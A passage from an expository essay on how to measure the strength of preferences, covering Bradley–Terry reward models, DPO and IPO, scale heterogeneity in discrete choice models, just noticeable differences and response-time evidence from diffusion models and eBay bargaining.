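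The method needs the Fechnerian assumption of one link function for all pairs, so the noise must be equally large at every step. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, state the rule in general form. If *F* is the link function and *F*⁻¹ turns a choice rate back into a utility difference, then

*P*(*a*, *c*) = *F*( *F*⁻¹(*P*(*a*, *b*)) + *F*⁻¹(*P*(*b*, *c*)) ).

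This rule fails when some pairs are easier to compare than others, as it did for Tversky and Russo's rectangles.

Errors in inferred preference strength can add up over a long chain of comparisons. Suppose annotators prefer an answer with one fewer spelling error 95 per cent of the time, however many errors there are. Ten such steps add up to log-odds of 29. If five steps lead from sound medical advice to dangerous advice, and annotators pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time at each step, those steps add up to only 6.9. Chaining would then make ten spelling errors more than four times as bad as dangerous advice.

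A good check is to connect the two ends of the chain through different intermediate options and see whether the totals agree. This is better than comparing the ends directly, because one of them is chosen almost every time and the choice rate is then a poor measure of how strong the preference is.

Baron and Leshner suggest a similar method for protected values, following the economist Thomas Schelling. Researchers would measure how people trade off small harms or small risks, and extrapolate to large ones. If someone needs at least $10 to accept a 1 in 10 million chance of an extinction, the implied loss to her from the extinction is $100 million. But this multiplies any error in her answer by 10 million. If she rounds the risk down to zero and accepts it for a cent, the implied loss falls to $100,000. Baron and Leshner also leave open whether people would accept such an extrapolation from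 their own answers. The method can't work for someone with a truly lexical preference, because no sum of money would make up for even the smallest risk.

### Near-certain preferences in training

When a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a comparison missing from its training data, it implicitly combines preferences it has already learned. Xu and Kankanhalli show that these predictions can be very sensitive to near-certain preferences. Suppose *b* beats *c* only 2 per cent of the time. If *a* beats *b* 98.01 per cent of the time, the predicted rate for *a* over *c* is 50 per cent. If that 98.01 rises to 99.99, the predicted rate is more than 99 per cent (the paper gives about 96). A difference of about two percentage points in one rate, which could come from chance in training, therefore changes the prediction from an even choice to a near-certain one. They prove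 that the problem arises for every smooth, increasing link function that approaches 0 and 1 at its ends.

Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the training data, one animal was preferred to a second 99 per cent of the time, and the second was preferred to the third at a rate that varied from 0 to 100 per cent. The data never compared the first with the third, and the model's preference between them sometimes jumped from near 0 to near 100 per cent after a comparatively small change in the data. Not all the jumps occurred where the theory predicted, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training contributed.

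Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a related problem in training the language model. Developers reward the model for high-scoring responses but penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually the version before this training. If *r* is the score and *τ* the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off multiplies the reference model's odds of producing *y* rather than *y′* by exp([*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)]/*τ*). If people always prefer *y* to *y′*, the Bradley–Terry formula requires an infinite score difference, so the trained model never produces *y′*, however large *τ* is.

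The observed choice rate can be 0 or 100 per cent even when people's real preferences are moderate. If 80 per cent of people prefer option *y*, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. With only one label per comparison, which is common in preference data, the observed rate is always 0 or 100 per cent. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) warns against treating a single label as proof that everyone agrees.

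Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF partly avoids the problem because reward models don't fit their data perfectly. Developers deliberately limit how closely the scores follow the labels, which keeps the score differences finite. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, lacks this protection. With a reward model, though, the size of a near-certain preference depends on how strongly developers limit the scores, just as it depended on the prior in the example of a hundred unanimous answers.

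Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps the objective bounded by replacing the log-odds of a choice, which can be infinite, with its probability, which can't exceed 1. Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often and people always prefer the first. DPO trains the model to produce only the first, whatever the value of *τ*. IPO trains it to produce the first 62 per cent of the time if *τ* is 1, and 99 per cent of the time if *τ* is 0.1, so the penalty still limits how far the model moves from the reference model.

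In a simulation with three responses and one label per pair, DPO always learned to produce only the overall winner, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when the penalty was strong. These toy examples did not use a language model, and the guarantee requires data that cover every response the reference model can produce. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between two compared responses but not how far each one moves from the reference. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the model can therefore move arbitrarily far from the reference if the data leave out some responses.

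The bounded objective makes training more stable, but it doesn't recover the strength of near-certain preferences. A choice probability can't exceed 1, so if everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, fixing a spelling error counts as much as fixing dangerous medical advice.

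## Why a person's noise cannot be told apart from intensity

Saturation affects only choice rates near 0 or 100 per cent. At moderate rates there is another problem, which appears when we compare people: choice rates measure utility differences relative to noise, and some people choose more noisily than others. If a person follows the Bradley–Terry model, her log-odds of choosing *x* over *y* are

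[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)] / *σ*,

where *σ* is her noise scale. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this formula to simulate annotators. If the noise scale doubles, an annotator who labelled a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time does so only 75 per cent of the time. If we multiply all of a person's utilities and her noise scale by the same number, none of her choice rates change. Her choices therefore identify the quotient but neither of its parts, however many choices we observe.

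Suppose Ann and Bob have to choose between two options together. Ann prefers the first by a utility difference of 2 and has a noise scale of 2. Bob prefers the second by 0.5 and has a noise scale of 0.5. Each has log-odds of 1 of picking their favourite, which means they pick it 73 per cent of the time. A researcher who sets both noise scales to 1 will estimate a utility difference of 1 for each of them and conclude that the two options tie on total utility, although Ann's true difference is four times Bob's. If we swapped their utility differences and noise scales, Bob would have the stronger preference, but the choice rates would be the same.

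The example assumes that Ann's and Bob's true utilities have a shared unit, which choices alone can't establish. Setting both noise scales to 1 imposes a shared unit by treating equally consistent preferences as equally strong. *DARC* (2026), a method for handling disagreement between annotators, does this when it derives scores from comparisons, because its formula gives each annotator a separate utility function but the same noise scale.

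A common noise scale does less harm when everyone is judging the same thing. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) also uses common noise parameters, because each evaluator's accuracy is usually unknown. But its evaluators are all estimating the same set of values, so ignoring differences in their noise mainly makes the estimates less accurate. When annotators have different preferences, a common noise scale partly determines how much each annotator's preferences count.

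### When the noise scale cancels

Ratios between one person's utility differences don't depend on her noise scale if it stays constant. If Ann's log-odds are 2 for one pair and 1 for another, the first difference is twice the second, whatever *σ* is. Choosing a bargain by the Nash product requires only these ratios. The table shows two possible bargains, with gains measured from the disagreement point. Ann and Bob have the same noise scales as before, 2 and 0.5.

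| | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities, *x* | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| True utilities, *y* | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Log-odds, *x* | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Log-odds, *y* | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The bargain *y* has the larger product whether we use the true utilities or the log-odds. Each bargain's product is the same in both cases because these two noise scales happen to multiply to 1. Other noise scales would divide both bargains' products by the same number, so *y* would still have the larger one. The sum, however, is larger for *x* when we use the true utilities and for *y* when we use the log-odds.

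The Nash product can select the wrong option if Ann is noisier about some subjects than others. Suppose *x* mainly raises her salary and *y* mainly improves her pension, which she finds harder to judge. If her noise scale is 4 whenever the pension is involved, her log-odds for *y* over disagreement fall from 1 to 0.5. The product for *y* is then 1.5, which is less than the 2 for *x*, so *x* is selected.

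One can look for this error by asking Ann to choose between *x* and *y* directly. If her noise were constant, her log-odds would be additive, so she would pick *x* with log-odds of 1.5, or 82 per cent of the time. In fact, her utility difference is 2 and her noise scale is 4, so she picks *x* only 62 per cent of the time. A couple of hundred answers per pair would usually be enough to detect the discrepancy, but not to identify which of the three comparisons was noisier.

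Checking whether annotators are noisier about medicine than about poetry requires comparisons that connect the two subjects. Their choices can't reveal this if they only compare answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory doesn't require this restriction. It proves, under some assumptions about how quality varies, that answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to label correctly. Comparisons across prompts could also help detect noise that varies by subject, if annotators can make sense of them.

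### The dispute over scale heterogeneity

Economists have argued for decades about whether statistical methods can separate noise from preferences. They call differences in noise between people "scale heterogeneity". Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed in 1993 that the problem also affects comparisons between data sets. Suppose the estimated weights on travel time and cost are both twice as large in one city as in another. Commuters in the first city may care twice as much about both, or they may choose with half the noise.

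Swait and Louviere proposed fitting two data sets separately, then jointly. The joint model uses the same weights for both, except that one free factor multiplies all the weights in one of them. If the joint model fits almost as well, a difference in noise is enough to explain the data. This helps show whether two groups trade time against money at the same rate, but it doesn't show that they care equally about saving time.

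The test can also indicate shared preferences where there are none. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated 5,000 pairs of samples in which one group had consistent preferences and the other chose at random. The weights estimated for random choosers are close to zero, as the other group's weights would be if multiplied by a factor close to zero. A researcher could therefore conclude that both groups have the same preferences and that one is very noisy. Correcting for the noise would then attribute strong preferences to people who chose at random.

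Louviere and others later argued that much of what looks like variation in taste between individuals is variation in noise. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, tried to test this with a model that allows for both. In it, each person's weight on an attribute is a common weight multiplied by a personal scale factor, plus a personal deviation. They fitted the model to ten surveys in which people chose among medical tests, mobile phones, pizza deliveries, holidays or charge cards. In all ten, a model with a personal scale factor scored better on two of their three statistical criteria than one with only normally distributed tastes. The scale factor helped the model fit both people who almost always decided by a single attribute and people who seemed to choose almost at random.

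Fiebig and colleagues acknowledged that multiplying all of a person's weights by a common factor can't be distinguished from changing her noise using observed choices. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose went further and concluded that a better fit is no evidence about noise. The weight a model estimates is a person's taste divided by her noise scale. If the logarithms of both are normally distributed across people, then so is the logarithm of the estimated weight, and the data can't show how much of its variation comes from taste and how much from noise.

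Hess and Rose demonstrated this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between routes that differed in time and cost. When they assumed normally distributed tastes, adding a random noise scale improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 307 points for one extra parameter. A gain that large would ordinarily be overwhelming evidence for the addition. When they instead assumed lognormal tastes that could be correlated with each other, the same addition improved the log-likelihood by only 3 points, so the first gain had come from the shape of the taste distribution.

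Two of their lognormal models show how little can be learned about noise from the data. In one, tastes for time and cost must be uncorrelated, and noise accounts for about 95 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of people's sensitivity to time. In the other, tastes can be correlated, and noise accounts for less than 1 per cent. The two models' log-likelihoods differ by less than 3 points.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that mixed logit, the standard model of varying tastes, already allows for differences in noise as long as the weights can be correlated. A noisier person has smaller weights on everything, so differences in noise make the weights correlated across people. Tastes also affect the correlation. People who respond to rebates on efficient appliances may also respond to cheap loans, while people who dislike debt want the rebate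 but not the loan. An estimated correlation of 0.3 between the two weights would be the net result of all such effects, including noise.

The usual form of the model by Fiebig and colleagues is therefore more restrictive than a full mixed logit. With ten attributes, it replaces 45 correlations with one parameter, which captures whatever correlation there is. Many applications also follow Fiebig and colleagues in not applying the scale factor to people's fixed liking for particular options. Hess and Train object that noise would shrink the weights on those likings too, so a scale factor that leaves them out can't represent noise.

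The objection seems decisive for models that use only choices and draw both tastes and noise from assumed distributions, but it has spread slowly. Hess and Train list more than a dozen mistaken claims from papers and referees' reports. *Guidance or Misdirection?*, a study of health preferences, still states that its model separates variation in tastes from variation in noise.

### What makes people noisier

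Hess and Rose recommend explaining differences in noise by observable factors, such as task difficulty. This works best when the same person answers under different conditions. If all of a person's estimated weights shrink by a fifth between the first and second half of a survey, the simplest explanation is that she became less consistent, since it would be odd for her to care a fifth less about everything half an hour later. Under that explanation, we can estimate from her choices how much her noise scale changed, but not its size in either half.

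Survey researchers often check whether the noise in a person's choices changes. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling*, a Finnish study, compared carers' first four choice tasks with their last four. Fatigue could make the later choices less consistent and practice could make them more consistent, so one can't correct for the effect without measuring it. Davis and colleagues analyse a survey in which people picked both the best and the worst item from a list. The two sets of choices implied the same preferences once the model allowed their noise to differ, even though the same people made both.

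Complexity also seems to add more noise to some people's choices than to others'. Fiebig and colleagues found, across ten surveys, that the personal scale factor accounted for far more of the improvement in fit when people chose medical tests or mobile phones than when they chose pizzas, holidays or charge cards. They suggest that people differ in how well they cope with complex options, and cite a finding that the ability to choose between insurance policies varies with cognitive ability. This fits the example of Ann's pension, but ten surveys are few, and the scale factor may partly reflect tastes, which is the problem Hess and Rose identified.

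Differences between people are harder to interpret. The Finnish study also tested education, age and the time people took as possible sources of noise. If more educated people had larger weights on everything, they might have read the questions more carefully or cared more about the answers. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a Dutch study, lets noise vary with the order and type of the tasks, which is safer because each respondent does several tasks. It can correct a person's own answers for tiredness, but it can't show whether one person is noisier than another or cares less.

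To compare Ann and Bob, a researcher needs a measure that depends on noise but not on preferences. Hess and Stathopoulos, for example, used people's engagement with a survey as additional evidence about their noise. Response times might also help, although people differ in how cautiously they answer.

### Money and equal ranges as a shared unit

If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, money can serve as a shared unit. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.02 units of utility to both Ann and Bob. Adding a dollar to an option raises Ann's log-odds of choosing it by 0.01 and Bob's by 0.04, because her noise scale is four times his. Each has log-odds of 1 of choosing their favourite option, so Ann would pay $100 to get hers and Bob would pay $25. The noise scale affects the option and the money equally, so it cancels, and the payments give the correct four-to-one ratio between the strengths of their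 preferences.

But a dollar probably matters more to a poor person. If Bob is poor and a dollar is worth 0.08 to him, he would pay only $6.25, so Ann's stake looks 16 times as large as his instead of four times. One could give poorer people's dollars more weight, but Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues there is no objective way to choose the weights. Existing estimates of how much an extra dollar is worth at different incomes all depend on strong assumptions about how to compare people's wellbeing.

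Willingness to pay is also difficult to estimate for people who give price little weight, because it is calculated by dividing by that weight. Many researchers assume that the weight is normally distributed, but Hess and Train show that average willingness to pay is then undefined, because some people's weights are arbitrarily close to zero. Assumptions about noise can also matter for a group, even though the noise scale cancels for each individual. In the Danish data, allowing noise but not tastes to vary cut the estimated value of an hour's travel from 38 to 9 kroner.

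Another approach is to set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for a rule of this kind in 1999, using utilities derived from lotteries. Dividing by the range cancels the noise scale, but it also removes any difference in how much is at stake for each person. With only two options, Ann and Bob both have a range of 1, so the result is again a tie. In the earlier bargain, if the disagreement point is the worst outcome for both, *x* totals 1.33 and *y* totals 1.5, although *x* has the larger sum of true utilities. Equal ranges are easier to defend as a way of giving people an equal say than as a measurement of their welfare. Adding one terrible option for Ann would also shrink the differences between all her others.

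### Just noticeable differences

The oldest proposal uses people's limited ability to tell options apart. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz suggested a similar rule in 1952, in which each person can distinguish a finite number of preference levels, and each step from one level to the next counts equally for everyone.

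Luce's example of coffee with sugar shows how such steps can be found from choices. Nobody can taste the difference one grain of sugar makes, so a person is indifferent between a cup with no sugar and one with a single grain, between one grain and two, and so on. But she isn't indifferent between no sugar and a whole spoonful. In Luce's model, she prefers *x* to *y* only if *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) is larger than a threshold *δ*, her just noticeable difference. If *x* is more than four such steps above *y*, and *y* is at most two steps above *z*, then the first gap is larger than the second in every utility function that fits her choices.

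Psychologists usually define a just noticeable difference as the smallest difference that a person detects 75 per cent of the time. That is odds of 3 to 1, which under the logistic link require a utility difference of *σ* ln 3, or about 1.1 times the noise scale. Ann's threshold is therefore 2.2 and Bob's is 0.55, and each of their stakes is 0.91 of a just noticeable difference. Edgeworth's rule gives a tie, as the sum of log-odds did. The rule treats the ratio of intensity to noise as the quantity that ought to count, and doesn't separate the two. Anyone who adds up utilities fitted with a common noise scale is applying the same rule, even if they don't intend to.

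Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that this rule matches common moral judgements. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the car park, and other drivers may not, so the rule reserves the nearest space for her. Ten cents' worth of bread makes a noticeable difference to a starving person, while someone who spends $500 a day wouldn't notice one more dollar, so the rule favours progressive taxation. They also cite Weber's law, which implies that just noticeable differences are equal steps on a logarithmic scale. If the law held for income, going from $100 to $200 a day would count as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000.

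The rule follows from an axiom called Consistency. Under this axiom, if a change affects only one person's consumption, society should prefer the change exactly when she does. Society, like each individual, is indifferent to changes below some threshold. The proof that each person's steps count equally is roughly as follows.

1. If only Ann's consumption changes and her utility rises by more than her threshold, she prefers the change, so society's welfare must rise by more than society's threshold.
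2. If Ann's utility rises by exactly her threshold or less, she is indifferent, so society must be indifferent too.
3. Since welfare changes continuously, one full step for Ann must raise it by exactly society's threshold, whatever anyone else has.
4. The same is true of Bob, so one step up for him makes up for one step down for Ann.

For allocations that are whole numbers of steps apart, social welfare is therefore the sum of everyone's utilities, each divided by that person's threshold. The controversial part is step 2, which requires society to ignore any change that the only affected person wouldn't notice. Without step 2, the axiom would allow many other weights, and welfare wouldn't have to be a sum.

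The economist Ng had derived the same rule in 1975 from a different axiom, that society should prefer a change if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers the opposite. Argenziano and Gilboa objected that this allows society to take a cent from one person without her noticing and give it to another who does notice. Ng replied that their own rule allows the same transfer. He also pointed out that Consistency is convincing only if people care about nothing but their own consumption. It is not useful for public goods, or for envy and altruism, where a change to one person's consumption affects others. Ng would hold utility levels fixed instead of consumption, but then the rule needs evidence beyond consumer choices.

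### Should people who notice more count for more?

The main objection to Edgeworth's rule is that it favours people who discriminate finely. Argenziano and Gilboa consider two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary, to be shared between a connoisseur and someone who knows little about wine. The connoisseur perceives many steps of quality between the bottles, so the rule gives her the excellent one. This seems especially unfair if she developed her taste because she was rich enough to drink good wine.

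Argenziano and Gilboa answer that the example leaves out the future. In their extended model, drinking good wine makes a person more sensitive to its quality later. Giving the beginner some of the good wine now can then be worthwhile, because two people will be able to appreciate it later instead of one. But a beginner who can't learn would still get the ordinary wine every time, since the model includes no other reason to give her the better one.

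The objection is stronger when a large threshold reflects inattention. If Ann answers a survey in the morning with a noise scale of 1 and in the evening with a noise scale of 2, Edgeworth's rule gives her preferences half as much weight in the evening. Being tired when she answered seems a strange reason for her welfare to matter less. The parking example is persuasive because we already believe that walking is harder for the disabled driver. If her smaller threshold only reflected more careful survey answers than the other drivers gave, it would be no reason to give her the space.

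Real annotators differ a good deal in how readily they call two things equal. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, individual annotators marked anywhere from 0 to 26 per cent of comparisons as ties. If these rates are taken at face value, an annotator who never marks a tie has a threshold near zero, and under Edgeworth's rule she would outweigh everyone else. She may see finer differences than the others, or she may just dislike marking ties. Any annotator who knew that the rule was in use could also gain influence by never marking one.

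## How response times reflect preference strength

A person who answers each of several questions the same way every time may still answer some of them faster than others. Psychologists have long known that close comparisons take longer. In the 1930s, D. M. Johnson asked people which of two lines was longer and found that they answered more slowly when the lines were closer in length. If the same is true of preferences, response times contain information about the strength of a preference that choices alone don't provide when a person always chooses the same option.

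### From times to utility differences

The chronometric function is the assumed relation between utility differences and response times. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, define it as a function *c* that gives a response time for each momentary utility difference. The response time is longest when the difference is zero and falls as the difference grows in either direction, until it reaches the person's shortest possible response time.

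An observer who knew *c* exactly could compute the size of the utility difference from each response time. Suppose *c*(*x*) is 0.3 + 1/(1 + |*x*|) seconds. Then a response time of 0.8 seconds implies a difference of 1, and 0.55 seconds implies a difference of 3. If the fraction is 1/(1 + |*x*|)² instead, the same times imply differences of about 0.4 and 1, so the second is about 2.4 times the first rather than three times. The inferred ratios therefore depend on the shape of *c*, just as ratios inferred from choice rates depend on the link function.

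### The diffusion model

This shape follows from the diffusion model, an account of how people decide. Roger Ratcliff proposed the model in 1978, and psychologists mostly used it for judgements about things like brightness. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note, the model usually does not refer to utility, so economists have to add that link.

In the model, a person choosing between *x* and *y* keeps a running total of evidence, *Z*, which starts at zero. Evidence for *x* raises the total and evidence for *y* lowers it. In a short time *dt*, the total moves by *v*·*dt* plus a random step with a mean of zero and a variance of *dt*. The drift rate *v* is the average speed at which evidence accumulates, and researchers usually assume that it is proportional to the utility difference *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*). The person chooses *x* if *Z* reaches *B* first, and *y* if it reaches −*B* first. A larger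 *B* means more response caution. The response time is the time *Z* takes to reach a boundary plus a fixed time for perceiving the options and pressing the key.

We can derive the choice rate and the mean decision time (without the fixed part) as follows.

1. If there were no boundaries, *Z* would at time *t* have a normal distribution with mean *vt* and variance *t*. The density at *B* divided by the density at −*B* is exp(−(*B* − *vt*)²/2*t*) / exp(−(*B* + *vt*)²/2*t*), which simplifies to exp(2*Bv*). Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, show that this ratio stays the same if we count only the paths that have not touched a boundary before *t*. The odds of choosing *x* are therefore exp(2*Bv*), and the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−2*Bv*)).
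2. Code a choice of *x* as +1 and a choice of *y* as −1. The mean choice is the probability of *x* minus the probability of *y*, which equals tanh(*Bv*). The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is 0 at zero and approaches 1 for large values.
3. *Z* ends at either *B* or −*B*, so its mean final position is *B*·tanh(*Bv*). The random steps average out to zero, so the mean final position must also equal the drift rate times the mean decision time. The mean decision time is therefore (*B*/*v*)·tanh(*Bv*).
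4. Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time leaves *v*/*B*.

The log-odds in step 1 are 2*Bv*, so someone who decides this way also follows the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows what the formulas give when *B* is 1 and time is in seconds.

| Preference for *x* | Drift rate | Rate of choosing *x* | Mean decision time | Mean choice | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 1.00 s | 0 | 0 |
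| Weak | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 2 | 98% | 0.48 s | 0.96 | 2 |
| Very strong | 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 s | 1.00 | 4 |

Between the last two rows, the choice rate rises by less than two percentage points, but the decision time falls by almost half. Response times could therefore help when choice rates saturate. A hundred unanimous choices show only that the log-odds are above about 3.5. If the true log-odds are 8, as in the last row, the times of those choices would let us estimate the log-odds to within about 0.8, provided we already know *B* and the fixed time.

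The last column gives *v*/*B*, which still depends on how cautious the person is. If *B* is the same for every question, it cancels from the ratios of one person's utility differences, as the noise scale does. Comparing two people, however, requires estimating drift and caution separately.

### Choices about risk, delay and sharing

People also answer slowly because they are tired, confused or distracted, which might obscure the effect of preference strength. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) analysed four data sets to test whether it does.

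| Choice | People | Questions each | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure amount or an even gamble, adapted to earlier answers | 61 | 30 | None |
| A sure amount or an even gamble, fixed list | 39 | 276 | None |
| $25 now or more money later | 41 | 216 | 3 seconds |
| A fairer or a more selfish division of money | 30 | 120 | 10 seconds |

Researchers used each person's choices to estimate a preference parameter, such as loss aversion, which is how many times more a lost dollar matters to them than a gained one. Each question has an indifference point, the parameter value at which someone would find both options equally good. If the options are nothing and an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, that value is a loss aversion of 1.6, because 1.6 × 7.50 = 12. In every data set, people were slowest on average when their own parameter was at the question's indifference point, and they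 answered faster the further it was from that point.

All 61 people in the first data set answered the $12 question first, and 44 refused the gamble. Their refusals show only that their loss aversion was above 1.6. But those who refused more quickly tended to be more loss-averse, judging by all 30 of their choices. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement between the rankings. It was 0.41 among the 17 who accepted, though with so few people this could be chance.

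Konovalov and Krajbich then took the questions with the most extreme indifference points in the other data sets and kept only the people who had given the popular answer. Response times still ranked these people fairly well, with correlations to the parameters estimated from all their choices of 0.50 for risk, 0.59 for delay, and 0.50 and 0.84 for two measures of how much people dislike unequal shares. These figures are rough because each group had only 19 to 26 people. In the risk group, which had 19, the true correlation could be anywhere from below 0.1 to nearly 0.8.

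Researchers can estimate preferences from response times alone. A single response time can't show which option someone chose, but comparing it with the response time to a second question can. Suppose a person takes five seconds to decide between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. If raising the later amount to $50 makes her slower, she probably chose the $25 the first time, because the better offer has brought her closer to indifference. If it makes her faster, she probably chose to wait.

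Konovalov and Krajbich tried this in three ways. They fitted the diffusion model to response times, first with the same caution and fixed time for everyone, then with separate values for each person. The third, simpler method takes the tenth of questions that a person answered most slowly and averages their indifference points. This works because very slow answers happen almost only near indifference, while quick ones can happen at any strength of preference. The table shows how well each set of estimates correlated with those based on choices.

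| Preference | Diffusion model, shared values | Diffusion model, separate values | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discounting of later money | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Dislike of having less than the other person | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Dislike of having more than the other person | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The separate fits failed for some people, including 16 of the 39 in the delay data, and the second column omits them. The simple method did better than the shared diffusion model on all four measures, but its correlations imply that response times account for only a fifth to a half of the variation in the choice-based estimates. Some of the remaining variation is error in those estimates, which also come from a limited number of choices.

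These correlations are high enough to rank people roughly by how they trade losses against gains, or money now against money later. They provide less evidence about utility differences. Two people with the same loss aversion can care about money to different degrees, and a correct ranking of people doesn't show that a preference with twice the drift rate is twice as strong.

### Slow choices and changes of mind

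In two of the data sets, people answered every question twice. Choices they later reversed had taken longer than choices they later repeated. The median times were 2.36 seconds for reversed choices and 1.4 seconds for repeated ones in the gambles, and 1.36 and 1.17 seconds in the delayed payments. This supports the idea that people choose more slowly when they value the options almost equally.

However, Konovalov and Krajbich found that slow choices were more likely to be reversed even among questions with the same estimated utility difference. The diffusion model above doesn't predict this. For a given drift rate and boundary, it implies that a slow choice is exactly as reliable as a fast one, because *t* cancels in step 1 of the derivation. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that the drift rate may vary between occasions, even for the same question, or that people may start out leaning towards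 one kind of option. If the drift rate varies, a slow answer partly reflects how close the choice felt at that moment, and it takes several answers to estimate the person's usual preference.

### Discount rates and snacks

Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, had already estimated preferences from response times, but for groups instead of individuals. In three studies with 712 people in total, they asked 27 questions such as "Would you prefer $54 today, or $55 in 117 days?" They used the choices to estimate one discount rate for each study, then used that rate to calculate the difference in value between the two payments in each question. This difference explained 54 per cent of the variation in average response time across questions.

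That figure is for averages over many people, and averaging removes most of the noise in individual answers. In one study with a mean response time of 3.4 seconds, one person took 59 seconds to answer a single question.

Chabris and colleagues then estimated the discount rates from response times alone. The results were close to the choice-based rates in one study (0.0051 and 0.0050) and further apart in the other two (0.0112 and 0.0094, and 0.0043 and 0.0060). The correlation was 0.97, but it was calculated from only three pairs of numbers. When they estimated separate rates for small, medium and large payments, the correlation fell to 0.82. They warn that their results don't mean one should estimate discount rates from response times.

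Another parameter in Chabris and colleagues' model is more relevant to preference strength. It measures sensitivity to value, or how much the log-odds of a choice rise with each extra dollar of value. They estimated it separately by payment size, once from response times and once from choices. The two sets of estimates rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.94, but the time-based estimates were only 46 to 76 per cent as large.

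Combining choices with response times may work better than using either alone. Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, compared the usual logit model, which uses only choices, with a diffusion model that also uses response times. Konovalov and Krajbich report that the diffusion model improved predictions of people's food choices. Response times can also put an upper limit on the strength of a preference when someone gives the same answer every time, as many of Clithero's participants did. Benkert and colleagues cite a 2022 study of decisions under risk by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani as further evidence that people decide faster when the options differ more in value.

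Options that are easy to compare are a problem for response times too. Savage's boy would presumably choose between the two bicycles immediately, which would imply a high drift rate in the diffusion model even though the utility difference is small. Konovalov and Krajbich list complexity, the size of the stakes and practice among the other influences on response times. Someone may also be slow because she is reasoning carefully towards a firm conclusion, although most of Konovalov and Krajbich's participants decided within about three seconds, which leaves little time for such reasoning.

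### Offers on eBay

Outside the laboratory, people can take hours to decide. Sellers on eBay can invite offers below their list price, and have 48 hours to respond to each one. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, analysed about a million of these exchanges. Sellers accepted higher offers faster and rejected them more slowly. The median time to accept fell from 2 hours to 0.8 hours as offers rose from 20 to 100 per cent of the list price, and the median time to reject rose from 1.3 to 1.8 hours as offers rose from nothing to 70 per cent. If sellers had decided in advance what they would accept, the size of an offer should not have affected how long they took.

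Sellers who receive better offers might also differ in how fast they respond, so Cotet and colleagues made 3,586 offers of their own for trading cards and varied the amounts almost at random. Sellers again accepted higher offers faster. The effect of offer size on rejection times was about as large as in the main data, but it was statistically distinguishable from zero only when the researchers also counted offers that had expired without an answer.

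The longer a seller took to reject a first offer, the more likely he was to accept a second offer of the same size relative to the list price. This suggests that he had been closer to accepting the first.

These patterns are clear across a million exchanges but much weaker for individual sellers. Of the 1,127 sellers with at least 50 acceptances or rejections, 69 per cent accepted better offers faster, but only 53 per cent rejected better offers more slowly. The pattern also reversed at the extremes, where sellers were quick to accept very low offers and to reject very high ones. Cotet and colleagues note that the diffusion model can produce such fast errors, but the sellers may also have had unusual goods, such as gift cards or scam products. Inferring strength from speed alone would mean attributing strong preferences to these sellers for choices that look like mistakes.

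Benkert and colleagues cite other evidence from outside the laboratory. Journal editors take longer to decide on a paper when its quality makes the decision close, and people who answer an online survey faster tend to approve more strongly of the answer they choose.

The parties to a negotiation would have a reason to fake their response times if a mediator used them to choose the terms of a deal. In experiments by Konovalov and Krajbich (*Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*), buyers rejected a seller's offer more slowly when doing so meant giving up a larger gain. The seller can infer from the delay how much the buyer values the good, so a buyer who understands this might reject every offer quickly.

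### The fixed part of a response time

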